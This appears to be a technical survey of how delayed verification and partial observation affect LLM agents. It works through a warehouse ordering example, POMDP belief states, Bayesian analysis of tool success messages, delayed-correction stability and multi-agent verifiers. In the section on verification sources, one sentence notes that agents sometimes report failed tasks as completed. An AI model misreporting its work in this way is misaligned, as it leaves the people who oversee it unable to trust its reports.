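# Delayed Feedback, Partial Observation and the Reliability of LLM Agents

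## What an agent can see, and when it learns the result

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop. The model reads text about a situation and chooses an action. A surrounding program carries out the action through a tool, such as a database query or a purchase order, and returns the output to the model as more text. Companies use these agents to write software, answer customers and keep records. In much of this work, the agent must act again before it receives any information on whether its last action succeeded, and it reads about only part of the system it is changing. Control engineers dealt with both conditions in machines long before language models existed, so much of the theory is old, but the evidence on agents is recent.

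Suppose an agent keeps one warehouse item, boxes of printer paper, at a target of 200 boxes. It places an order every day, and each order arrives before the next day's count. Staff count the boxes every morning, but the figure reaches the agent five days late. Write x(t) for the stock on the morning of day t, u(t) for that day's order and d(t) for that day's sales. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − d(t),

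and on day t the agent reads x(t−5). Any information that shows whether an earlier action was correct is a verification signal, and the time (or the number of steps) between the action and the signal is the verification delay, δ. In the warehouse δ is five days, counted from the morning when the delivery stands on the shelf.

Each day the agent observes (reads a count), chooses (a quantity), acts (sends the order) and observes again. In the warehouse, the second observation does not yet show the result of the action. Saturday's new figure describes Monday morning, and the order sent on Friday will not show up in a count until the following Thursday.

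The agent does have a text record of its own past. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a rule that maps histories to actions. The history is the list of actions and observations so far. A program turns this list into a prompt, and the model's reply determines the next action. Scratchpads and written reflections change the prompt, but the rule still maps a text history to an action. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) treats the interaction history itself as the "state". This is convenient because the agent can always read its own history, but it removes the problem of partial observation by definition, without solving it. The state that matters to the warehouse owner is the number of boxes on the shelf, which can change while the history stays the same.

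The environment can also change while the model is still computing. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, drops the usual assumption that agent and environment share one clock, because objects keep moving while the robot's software computes its next action. A few seconds of computation hardly matter for a daily order of paper, but they matter a good deal for a robot arm, where δ has to be measured in seconds rather than steps.

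### Late, sparse, partial and noisy feedback

People often treat four feedback problems as one. Each can occur without the others, and fixing one may not help with another.

Feedback is late when it is complete and correct but describes an earlier moment. Suppose a warehouse sells exactly 20 boxes every day, and on Saturday its agent reads Monday's count of 180. From Monday to Friday the agent ordered 110 boxes and the warehouse sold 100, so the agent can calculate Saturday's stock exactly, as 190. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) describes the general method, which combines the last observed state with the actions taken since to form an enlarged state. This turns the delayed problem back into an ordinary one. The paper also notes that late observations and late actions are equivalent when the delay is constant. A warehouse with live counts and five-day deliveries therefore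 poses much the same problem as one with quick deliveries and five-day-old counts.

The trick gives today's stock exactly only because sales never vary. If daily sales vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 boxes, the uncertainty about today's stock grows to 5 × √5, or about 11 boxes, over the five days. So in a system with any randomness, delay makes the present uncertain. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a dissertation, notes for a similar reason that delayed processes resemble partially observable ones, but it distinguishes the two because a delayed observer receives a true but old state.

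Feedback is sparse when signals arrive for only a few of the agent's actions. For example, a purchasing agent might have a live, exact stock count, the suppliers' prices and the firm's purchasing rules, while a manager checks one order in fifty against the rules on the day the agent places it. The agent can see everything about the warehouse, and the manager's verdicts are prompt and accurate, but the other forty-nine orders never get one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) makes a related distinction, analyzing observations that arrive late separately from those that never arrive.

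Sparse feedback is usually late as well. In SMB Bench, the simulation in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), a model runs a wholesaler's produce-buying desk for 90 days and receives one grade, after the last day, based on the change in the value of the business. That grade comes 89 days after the first morning's purchases.

Under partial observation, an agent's observations don't determine the true state, even when every one arrives on time and without error, because different states can produce the same observation. In *MerchantBench* (2026), a simulated online shop, the agent can look up a supplier's current price, stock and shipping time, but it can't see the flag that marks an abnormal event, the probability of such an event, or the date when conditions will return to normal. A price rise that ends tomorrow and one that lasts three weeks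 therefore look identical today, although they call for different orders.

Noisy observation is the most familiar of the four. The count covers the whole stock and arrives the same morning, every day, but the scanner is randomly off by a few boxes in either direction. Averaging nine independent counts cuts the typical error to a third of that of a single count. Repeated lookups would not help the shopkeeper in MerchantBench, who would get the same price each time.

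Partial observation and delayed feedback can easily occur together. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes business software in which an action has an effect that the tool's response leaves out. The agent learns of the effect only some steps later, when a result contradicts its expectations.

### The formal model and the belief state

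The standard model of acting without full sight of the state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It goes back to work on control in the 1960s. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for artificial intelligence as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of states, here every possible condition of the warehouse, such as the number of sound boxes and the number of damaged ones.
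- A is the set of actions: the possible order quantities, and perhaps a request for a recount.
- T(s, a, s′) is the transition function, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Random sales enter here.
- R(s, a) is the reward, for instance a penalty for every box above or below the target.
- Ω is the set of observations, the figures that can appear on the agent's screen.
- O(s′, a, o) is the observation function, the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′.

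"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The reward depends on the true state, so the agent may be incurring penalties in a state it cannot identify. The model treats actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. A recount, for example, is an action that takes time and improves what the agent can do afterwards.

All four complaints fit into this one structure. With noise, O assigns probability to several figures for a single state. Under partial observation in the narrow sense, O gives the same figure for several states. When feedback is sparse, the observation on most days is "nothing". Lateness fits if the state includes the last five days' counts as well as today's, and O returns the oldest. In this broad mathematical sense, late and noisy observations are often forms of partial observability too, which probably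 explains some of the confusion in ordinary usage.

Since the agent cannot read off the state, it needs a substitute. Kaelbling and colleagues consider the most probable state and reject it, because an agent that acts on its best guess has no way to take account of how unsure it is, and so no reason to stop and check. Their choice is the belief state b, a probability distribution over all the states. After action a and observation o, the new probability of a state s′ is

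b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, given the old probabilities and the action. Multiplying by O weights each prediction by how likely the observation is in that state, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Their worked example has four squares in a row, with the goal at the third. The other three look alike, and the agent starts with probability 1/3 of being in each of them. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. After the agent moves east, but before it observes anything, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then does not observe the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east again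 and still does not observe the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. The agent has seen only identical squares, but it has a fair idea of its position because it kept track of its actions and of what it did not observe.

A correct belief state b is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has b, no further detail of the history would improve its knowledge of the present state. An ordinary LLM agent does not compute a belief state and instead works from the history as text. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories with the same belief state can lead a model to different actions merely because their wording or order differs. They concede that the full history contains at least as much information as the belief state, but object that the model must recompute the probabilities from raw text at every step and does so unreliably.

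Their remedy is a separate module that computes b and shows the model only b. They report better results with it on two test problems, but the module needs T and O in advance. Someone might write these down for the paper warehouse, but it is hard to see who could do so for a company's whole database.

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) use an approximation in words. One model keeps a list of short claims about the environment, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model chooses actions from the list. The team tested this design in text adventure games against versions of the same models trained to act directly, without a list. Average success was 14.5 percentage points higher with the list for a model with 3 billion parameters and 5.3 points higher for one with 4 billion. On the cooking game, however, the larger model did worse with the list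 (69.0%) than without it (75.5%). Because the models and game worlds were small, the result supports only the claim that an explicit record of uncertainty can help.

### Where verification signals come from

A belief state is only as good as the observations that correct it. An agent working in an organisation gets these observations from a few sources. The delays below are order-of-magnitude estimates from ordinary practice, not measurements.

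| Source | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool response | Seconds | Effects beyond the tool itself; whether a timed-out request went through |
| Test | Seconds to hours | Any behaviour for which nobody wrote a test |
| Database read | Under a second, plus the time copies take to update | Fields outside the query; recent changes, if the copy is old |
| Second model | Seconds to minutes | Facts absent from the material it receives; errors that both models share |
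| Human review | Hours to days | Items that nobody opens; details that a hurried reader skips |
| Real-world outcome | Days to months | Which of many earlier actions caused it |

The list leaves out the agent's own statement that it has finished, because the agent bases that statement on the same information it used to act. Agents also sometimes report failed tasks as completed.

Agents rely most on the tool response. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response an agent receives from the effect on the server. Many agent designs assume that the two always match, but on ordinary networks they sometimes differ. For example, an agent orders 20 boxes of paper, the connection times out and the agent receives an error, although the supplier has the order. If the agent tries again, 40 boxes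 arrive. Reading the database before the second attempt would usually prevent this, but the read may go to a copy that does not yet contain the first order. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore let a check return "unknown" as well as true or false. They also warn against checks that test only whether a record exists, since a half-written invoice would pass.

An agent that reads the right record can still miss damage elsewhere. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow, a commercial system for company records, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one of their cases, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, which puts the employee over a three-item limit and triggers a workflow that lowers their security clearance. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which removes equipment the employee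 is no longer cleared to have. Every tool response indicates success. When the researchers gave agents a log of all the database changes, task success rose up to sevenfold, so much of the failure came from missing information rather than poor reasoning. However, such logs are slow and costly, often require special access rights, and don't show the workflows that produce the changes.

A second model scoring the transcript of such a case would read the same row of successes. Real-world outcomes avoid this problem, but they arrive late and in bulk. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated online business, the agent pays for stock and shipping immediately, while the revenue from a shipped order stays in escrow for a few days, where refunds reduce it. By the time the agent can tell from the revenue whether a purchase was sensible, it has made several more. The quick signals generally cover only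 narrow questions, and evidence of whether the work was good overall tends to come last.

### Average success and reliability

Two warehouse agents may each place a correct order on 95 days out of 100 and still differ greatly in how far their owner can depend on them. If one fails only on public holidays, a person can take over on those days, but this isn't possible if the other's failures are unpredictable. The errors may also differ in size, with one agent ordering five boxes too few and the other five thousand too many. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to separate reliability from the average success rate. Reliability concerns how consistently an agent behaves over repeated runs, how well it withstands changed conditions, whether its failures are predictable, and how bad they are. Late and partial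 feedback can make failures worse. If an unpredictable failure shows at once, the owner has only one day's order to correct, but if it takes five days to show, it can affect five more orders before anyone knows of it.

Researchers use several methods to study how often delayed feedback and partial observation cause agents to fail, and what helps. Theory can prove what follows in a system with stated rules, but not that a real agent behaves like that system. Simulations put actual models into such systems and let researchers vary the delay or what is hidden from the agent. Comparing agents' records with the true state of the system afterwards exposes errors that the agents did not report. Repeated tests of the same task measure how much an agent's behaviour varies. Only observation of deployed systems shows how long failures last in real use, but it gives researchers the least control.

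## Theory: why hidden states and late results make errors hard to trace

If an error never appeared on an agent's screen, the agent can only infer it from what it knows about its tools and from later results. In a system with stated rules, simple arithmetic shows how much the agent can infer.

### Success messages that carry little information

Suppose that 5% of an agent's orders for printer paper go wrong, for example because the supplier books the wrong quantity. The ordering tool returns a success message for every good order. It also returns one for 90% of the faulty orders, because it checks only that the supplier's server accepted the request. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an order is faulty despite the message:

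P(fault | success) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 1.00 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.995 ≈ 4.5%.

The message has lowered the chance of a fault by only half a percentage point. An error message would prove that the order was faulty, since good orders never produce one, but only one in ten faulty orders produces an error message.

Now let the agent read the order back from the supplier's own records. This check catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of good orders. If it comes back clean, the agent updates again, starting from 4.5%:

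P(fault | success, clean read) = (0.05 × 0.0452) / (0.05 × 0.0452 + 0.98 × 0.9548) ≈ 0.24%.

The same figures are easier to follow as counts, here for 20,000 orders.

| Orders | Faulty | Good | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| Tool reports success | 900 | 19,000 | 4.5% |
| Success, then a clean read | 45 | 18,620 | 0.24% |
| Success, then a flagged read | 855 | 380 | 69% |

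About three flags in ten are false alarms, so a flag justifies checking an order but hardly justifies cancelling it. A clean read is stronger evidence that an order is good than the success message is, because a clean read is almost 20 times as likely for a good order as for a faulty one, while the ratio for the success message is only 1.1.

The calculation assumes that the read catches faults that got past the tool as reliably as it catches other faults, which may be false. If the read goes to a copy that sometimes repeats the quantity requested instead of the quantity booked, it might catch only half of the faults that got past the tool. The chance of a fault after a clean read would then be 2.4%, ten times the calculated figure.

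Many agents have no way to record that a conclusion has, say, a 4.5% chance of being wrong. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises memory systems that store conclusions from partial evidence as settled facts. Suppose an agent has written "order placed" in its notes twenty times, each time because of a success message, and each note has a 4.5% chance of being wrong. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one note is wrong is about 60%. If a clean read had confirmed every order, that chance would be just under 5%.

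### Two hundred actions before the first result

An agent that takes 40 actions a day and sees each result five days later will take 200 actions before it learns the result of the first. If 5% of them go wrong at random, about ten will be faulty. A misunderstanding does more damage, because an agent that believes a carton holds one box when it holds ten will repeat the error in every order for five days.

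When results arrive, the agent has to decide which of its earlier actions caused them, a problem called credit assignment. This is easy if each result includes an order number, but many results are totals, such as a monthly bill that is €900 too high. If ten of 200 orders were faulty, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible sets of ten, and a single total rules out only some of them.

Even one faulty order can take a long time to find when results arrive late. Suppose the agent can test whether a group of orders contains the fault, and halves the group after each test. It needs at most eight tests to search 200 orders. If it can read each result from a database immediately, the search takes minutes. If each result takes five days to arrive and the next test depends on it, the search takes 40 days, during which the agent takes another 1,600 actions.

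The agent could avoid these problems by waiting for each result before acting again. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes waiting as a common workaround in robotics, but often an impractical or unsafe one, since a car can't pause for a slow sensor while an obstacle approaches. The purchasing agent could wait safely, but it would then take only one action every five days instead of 200.

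Credit assignment also makes agents harder to train. In Agent-BRACE, the system with a written list of beliefs, Singh and colleagues rewarded the action-choosing model only for winning a game. They rewarded the list-writing model for winning too, but also scored it at every step, partly with a judge model that could see the true state of the game. When they removed the step-by-step scores and rewarded only the final result, average success fell from 79.3% to 60.8% for the larger model, but only from 72.8% to 71.3% for the smaller one. Removing just the judge's scores from the larger model's training lowered average success by 4 points, but raised success on the cooking game from 69% to 82%. Frequent feedback therefore helped in some of these tests, but its benefit varied widely. It also depended on a judge with access to the true state, which an agent's owner usually doesn't have.

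### Accurate records that leave out the demand

Suppose a warehouse opens each morning with 20 boxes, and customers want 10, 20 or 30 boxes, each on a third of days. When they want 30, the stock runs out and the sales log shows 20. Statisticians call such an entry censored because the true value, in this case demand, is at or above the recorded one. Average demand is 20 boxes a day, but average sales are only 16.7.

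An agent that mistakes sales for demand might therefore cut the morning stock to 17. The log will then show 10, 17 and 17, with an average of 14.7, so the agent cuts the stock to 15, and after the next round to 13. Each new log makes it look as if the warehouse was holding too much paper. Every entry is correct and arrives on time, but the log leaves out the customers who went elsewhere. If it marked the days when stock ran out, the agent could read an entry of 20 as "20 or more". To learn how much more, the warehouse would have to pay to hold extra stock for a while.

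An LLM agent's memory can have a similar gap. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent with limited storage should decide which facts about a user to keep. If the agent discards a fact, it never learns whether the fact would have been useful. If it stores the fact, the record starts at zero and changes to one when a later conversation uses the fact. The general problem is called "apple tasting", after a shopper who can find out whether an apple is good only by buying it.

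Delay makes the zeros ambiguous, because a fact may be useless or may not have come up yet. Suppose half of all stored facts eventually prove useful, 80% of those within 30 days. A fact still at zero after 30 days then has a chance of (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%, of proving useful later. Ji and colleagues assume that the agent knows the share of uses that occur within the window, which this calculation requires. They also assume that the delay does not depend on the fact's content, which is doubtful for, say, a detail that matters only for an annual tax return.

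### How delay enlarges the decision problem

A Markov decision process is a POMDP in which the agent sees the whole state. If the state arrives d steps late, the agent has to choose its action from the enlarged, or augmented, state

(s, a₁, a₂, …, a_d),

where s is the last observed state and a₁ to a_d are the actions since. With 10 states and 4 possible actions, there are 10 × 4ᵈ augmented states. That makes 40 for a delay of one step, 10,240 for five and more than 10 million for ten. For an agent with 200 actions outstanding, the number has 122 digits.

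Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) give the general result in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*. They consider observations that arrive late, actions that take effect late and costs that are collected late. For both constant and random delays, they show how to convert the delayed process into one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* credits the earlier idea of the augmented state to Bertsekas (1987) for late actions and to Altman and Nain (1992) for late observations.

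The proof relies on the idea that the timing of a cost does not matter, provided the calculation discounts the cost properly. If money loses 1% of its value per day, a €100 charge due in five days counts as €95.10 today. A constant delay scales every cost by the same factor, so the best course of action does not change.

The equivalence means that delay makes the problem larger but doesn't change its kind. An agent that has to learn from experience what to do in each augmented state needs far more experience than it would without the delay. Knowledge of the system can greatly reduce the number of states. If the four actions are orders for 0, 1, 2 or 3 boxes and the stock never runs out, only the total of the last five orders matters. There are 16 possible totals, so the 10,240 combinations shrink to 160.

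Other kinds of imperfect feedback require the agent to remember more. When some observations never arrive, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* adds to the agent's memory a count of the steps since the last one. *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (1999) proves that when observations are both noisy and k steps late, the agent needs its belief state from k steps ago and all its actions since. It also shows that better or faster observations never reduce the best achievable result, and that as k grows without limit, the problem becomes one with no observations. Both findings apply to an ideal decision maker, but a real LLM agent may well do worse when its prompt includes correct but distracting text.

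Random delays are hardest to handle under partial observation, because reports can arrive out of order. Suppose Thursday's stock count reaches the agent before a report from Tuesday. If Thursday's count revealed the whole state, the agent could ignore Tuesday's report. But if Tuesday's report mentions a leaking roof, which a count of boxes would not show, the agent has to recompute its estimate of the state from Tuesday onward. Karamzade and colleagues show that this case still reduces to an ordinary POMDP, but the state must include every observation still on its way, and the number of states grows exponentially.

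### Belief states in LLM agents

In theory, a belief state would address several of these difficulties, since it records the 4.5%. Chattopadhayay and Halder add that people can audit a belief state held outside the model, which should help them find the step where an agent went wrong. Agent-BRACE provides the more detailed evidence on LLM agents. Its acting model receives the goal, the current list of claims and the latest observation, but not the earlier history, so the prompt stays about the same length throughout the game.

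Singh and colleagues also tested whether the degrees of uncertainty matter. When they replaced the seven labels with two, "confirmed" and "unknown", average success fell from 79.3% to 65.3% for the larger model and from 72.8% to 68.3% for the smaller. A version with a plain prose summary scored 45.3% and 39.4%, but the team had not trained the summarising model, so the fairer comparison is with an untrained model that used the labels. That model reached 56.7% and 51.3%, a gain of 11 to 12 points from labelled claims.

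The labels were only moderately accurate. The paper measures them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The labels' score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps. The paper describes this as below the chance level of 0.25, but 0.28 is above that level and therefore worse than chance. Part of the problem is that the scoring treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, while the judge model found 68% of the early claims with that label to be true. The judge found at least 95% of the "confirmed" claims to be true, and an agent is most likely to act on those.

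All of this depended on a list of what to track, such as the agent's location, the exits and the objects it carries. When the team removed this guidance and the initial training on example lists, the larger model's average fell to 69.3%, below the 74.0% of the version that used no list. What to list is fairly obvious in a text adventure, but in the company database that Gupta and colleagues built, probably no one would list the workflow that lowers a clearance until it had caused a problem.

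### Checking a missing fact or predicting it

An agent with an uncertain belief can query the environment, which takes time, or rely on a prediction, which may be wrong. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) gives a rule for choosing between them. Its system, AEC, first drafts several plans and lists the facts each one depends on, for example that the microwave is open. For each missing fact, a model estimates the probability that it is true and how uncertain the estimate is. AEC queries the environment if the probability is close to 50% or the uncertainty is high. Otherwise it accepts the prediction and drops the plans that conflict with it.

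AEC keeps predictions and checked facts in separate stores. New predictions draw only on checked facts, so one guess cannot become evidence for the next. Before the agent acts, a verifier tests the chosen plan against the checked facts alone. A wrong prediction can therefore eliminate a good plan, but it cannot get a bad one approved. Qu proves that

P(plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p),

where the sum covers every fact p added after the start and ε(p) is the chance that its recorded value is wrong. With five such facts and a 2% error rate for each, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 90%. With thirty, the guarantee drops to 40%.

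The proof assumes that the initial facts are correct and that the verifier never approves an unworkable plan when its facts are correct. The verifier therefore needs an accurate model of what every action does, which is realistic for a simulated kitchen but not for a company database with hidden workflows. Late reads also weaken the guarantee, because a fact may have changed since the system recorded it.

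On ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, AEC completed 98.7% of the tasks, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system. This difference is smaller than one task, which is worth 0.75 points. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, AEC scored 58.6 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 54.8 for the best alternative. The test without the verifier is more informative. On ALFWorld, removing it raised the failure rate from 2% to 9% and the rounds of replanning from three to six. Qu also claims that AEC replans less than other agents, but reports replanning figures only for versions of AEC.

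The system's success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks was 88% at first and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of learning from its failed attempts. ALFWorld makes failures visible, and an agent whose failures went unnoticed could not improve in this way.

### The limits of passing work between models

Companies often divide a task among several models, with a planner, a worker and a critic. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a limit on what this division can achieve. Let E be all the information that enters from outside, including the user's request and every tool response, and let V(E) be the lowest expected loss that an ideal decision maker could achieve with E. However many models take part, the expected loss of their final decision is at least V(E). Their messages to each other can rework E, but they add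 no information about the correct answer beyond what E contains.

In the paper order example, the chance of a fault is still 4.5% after a critic rereads the success message. The independent read lowers it to 0.24% because it adds new information. Ao and colleagues prove more generally that a further signal never raises the lowest achievable loss and, unless it is redundant, lowers that loss for at least some decisions.

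They also derive a rule that a case should go to a person when the expected loss from proceeding exceeds the cost of review. Suppose a faulty order costs €100 and a €2 review always finds the fault. An order with only a success message should go to review because its expected loss is €4.52, while one with a clean read can proceed without review because its expected loss is only €0.24.

Messages between models can lose information that this rule needs. Suppose half of a batch has passed the independent read, but the worker reports only "all orders placed". The reviewer then has to assign every order the average risk of 2.4%, so the best option is to review them all at €2 each. With the full information, the average cost would be €1.12, so the summary, though true, adds €0.88 per order.

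The researchers tested these ideas with 200 multiple-choice questions. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered 90.7% correctly when it saw the question. When one copy of the model wrote an analysis and a second answered from that text, accuracy fell to 41.2%. With five copies in a row, it was 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But the later copies never saw the question, and the first had instructions not to answer it. Few real systems withhold the task from the model that must complete it, so these figures show how much a prose summary can lose but don't measure how well teams of models usually perform.

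A chain of three copies reached 75.2% accuracy when they passed on a probability for each answer, compared with 58.1% on the same 50 questions when they passed on prose. This comparison is also biased towards the probabilities, because the first model could in effect give its answer. The clearest test of new information used questions about 200 invented entities. Accuracy on these rose from 24.3% without a lookup tool to 82.7% with one. On the ordinary questions, access to Wikipedia did not improve accuracy over the model alone.

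A critic can still be useful under this theorem, because V(E) describes an ideal reader, and a language model may miss something that is plainly in its prompt. A second reading can catch the mistake without any new information. The theorem also covers only a single final decision about a fixed situation, whereas a purchasing agent makes a series of decisions, and each order changes the stock that later observations describe.

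### Applying the theory to a particular agent

The inputs to these calculations, such as a given agent's fault rate and the share of faults that its tools report as successes, have to be measured because they can't be derived from theory. If 20% of orders were faulty instead of 5%, the chance of a fault after the same success message and clean read would be 1.1%, almost five times as high.

The theory also cannot predict what an agent will do with the information it has. An agent may read a flag and carry on, or spend an hour rechecking orders that were correct. Two agents with the same tools and delay face the same limits, but one can still fail far more often than the other.

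## Theory: when delayed correction makes errors grow

An agent that receives accurate reports can still make an error larger if the reports arrive late and it corrects too much of the reported error at once. Suppose the paper warehouse has held 300 boxes for a week, 100 above its target of 200, when an agent takes over the ordering. Customers buy exactly 20 boxes a day. Each day the agent orders 20 boxes to replace them, then adjusts the order to correct a fraction β of the difference between the latest count and the target. With β = 0.5, a reported surplus of 100 cuts the order by 50 boxes, from 20 to −30. Assume for now that the supplier takes boxes back and that customers wait when the stock runs out.

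If e(t) is the stock on day t minus the target, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − β e(t−δ).

The fraction β is the correction gain. With a live count, δ is zero and the error is multiplied by 1 − β every day. A gain of 0.5 halves the surplus daily, and a gain of 1 removes it in one day. If the gain is between 1 and 2, the stock overshoots the target but still settles. If it is above 2, each error is larger than the one before.

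When the count is five days old, a gain of 0.5 has a very different effect.

| Day | Error in the latest count | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | −150 |
| 7 | 0 | −225 |
| 12 | −225 | 25 |
| 17 | 25 | 462.5 |

The stock reaches its target on day 2, but the counts keep showing a surplus of 100 until day 5. The agent therefore removes 50 boxes six times, 300 in total, to correct a surplus of 100. On day 7 the count shows the stock exactly on target, but the warehouse is 225 boxes short. By day 27 the shortfall is about 950, and each swing is roughly twice the size of the last. With a gain of 0.2, the same surplus turns into a shortfall of 60 and then a surplus of 34, and the swings die out.

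An agent could avoid much of this by accounting for the corrections it has already sent, a method called predictive compensation. The agent here reacts only to the old count.

### The stability ceiling

To find the gain at which the swings stop dying out, substitute e(t) = zᵗ into the rule. This gives

z^(δ+1) − z^δ + β = 0.

The error dies out if every solution z, real or complex, has an absolute value below 1. As β rises from zero, the first solutions to reach an absolute value of 1 have the form z = cos θ ± i sin θ, and the error then swings forever at a constant size. Now write the equation as z^δ (z − 1) = −β. Comparing the absolute values of the two sides gives β = 2 sin(θ/2), and comparing their angles gives δθ + (π + θ)/2 = π, so θ = π/(2δ+1). The rule is therefore stable only for

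0 < β < 2 sin(π/(4δ+2)).

One full oscillation at the ceiling takes 2π/θ = 4δ + 2 steps. At or below a lower threshold, δ^δ/(δ+1)^(δ+1), a constant starting error shrinks without crossing zero.

| Delay δ | Highest gain without overshoot | Stability ceiling | Full swing at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 steps |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 steps |

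For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the ceiling. The delay is measured in steps, so the ceiling also depends on how often the agent makes corrections. If an agent corrects with every action and always has 200 results outstanding, the ceiling is below 0.8%.

A low gain leaves a larger lasting error when deliveries are consistently wrong. Suppose the supplier packs ten boxes too many into every delivery. The stock can settle only when the daily correction cancels the extra ten, which happens at a surplus of 10/β. With live counts and a gain of 1, that is 10 boxes. With five-day-old counts the gain must stay below 0.285, so the lasting surplus is at least 35 boxes.

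The prediction of endless growth depends on allowing returns and waiting customers. If the agent can't order fewer than zero boxes, the stock can fall by at most 20 a day. From the same start and with a gain of 0.5, the stock then enters a cycle between 110 and 385 boxes that repeats exactly every 25 days. The linear rule correctly predicts that the stock will not settle, but it doesn't give the final size of the swings.

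### Several agents and a late verifier

*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) extends this rule to a group of agents that exchange claims while a verifier corrects them late. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, who revised it substantially on 16 September 2026. Its contribution is to apply older mathematical results to verification among LLM agents, and Itkin credits the exact stability region to a 1994 paper by Kuruklis.

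In the model, each agent holds a number, for example an estimate of a city's population. A few agents, the correctors, have verified evidence and always hold the true value. The errors of all the others form a list e(t), which changes by the rule

e(t+1) = (I − ηL) e(t) − β e(t−δ) + ηg.

In the first term, each agent moves towards its neighbours by a fraction η of the difference between them. The matrix L represents the connections between agents. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of an agent's connections, and each other entry is minus the weight of one connection. Itkin calls L the grounded Laplacian because it leaves out the rows and columns of the correctors. The second term is the late verifier, which pulls every agent towards the truth. Its gain is ηκ, where κ is the verifier's strength. The last term, g, is a constant push from faulty agents. The model assumes that the verifier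 always has access to the truth, and it does not include detection. Itkin treats the onset of hallucinations in a separate paper.

Since influence between any two agents is equal in both directions, the group's error splits into patterns, or modes, that evolve independently. Each mode has a strength x(t) that follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) − β x(t−δ) + constant, with a = 1 − ημ,

where μ is one of the eigenvalues of L. Apart from the constant, this is the warehouse rule with a in front of the first term.

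Suppose a corrector, agent A and agent B are connected in a row, in that order, and η is 0.3. The error then has two modes: one in which A and B are wrong in the same direction, and one in which they are wrong in opposite directions. Each round of discussion removes 79% of the opposite-direction error but only 11% of the same-direction error, because A and B largely agree with each other and only A hears the corrector.

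For a between 0 and 1, the highest safe gain follows from two equations in an angle θ:

a = sin((δ+1)θ) / sin(δθ) and β = sin θ / sin(δθ).

At a delay of two steps, they reduce to β = ½(√(a² + 4) − a). The ceiling is then 0.65 for the shared error and 0.90 for the opposed error, so the group is stable only below 0.65. Itkin proves that the slowest mode always sets the limit when no mode has a negative a. If B becomes a corrector too, only A can be wrong, and the ceiling rises to 0.82. Under these conditions, adding correctors never lowers the ceiling.

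If the system is stable and the faulty push g is constant, the agents' errors settle at (L + κI)⁻¹g, which is generally not zero. As with the oversized deliveries, the delay limits how large κ can be and therefore how small the remaining error can be, even though the delay doesn't appear in this expression.

Messages between the agents can also arrive late. If they take τ steps, as long as the verifier's corrections, both act on the error from τ steps earlier and their gains add up. The group is then stable only if η(μ + κ) stays below 2 sin(π/(4τ+2)) for the largest μ. For a delay of two steps, this limit is 0.618. In the row of three, discussion alone contributes 0.785, so the group is unstable even without a verifier.

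The first version of the preprint *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) presented equal message and verification delays as the most unstable case. The revision drops this claim and gives a counterexample with a discussion gain of 0.1 and a verification gain of 0.784. When messages and verification are each delayed by one step, the errors die out. When messages are instant and verification takes two steps, the total delay is the same but the errors grow.

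### Where to place the correctors

An organisation that can afford only a few correctors has to choose which agents to give them to. Itkin proposes choosing them one at a time, always picking the agent where a corrector most reduces a quantity called coherence,

H = trace of (L + κI + W)⁻¹,

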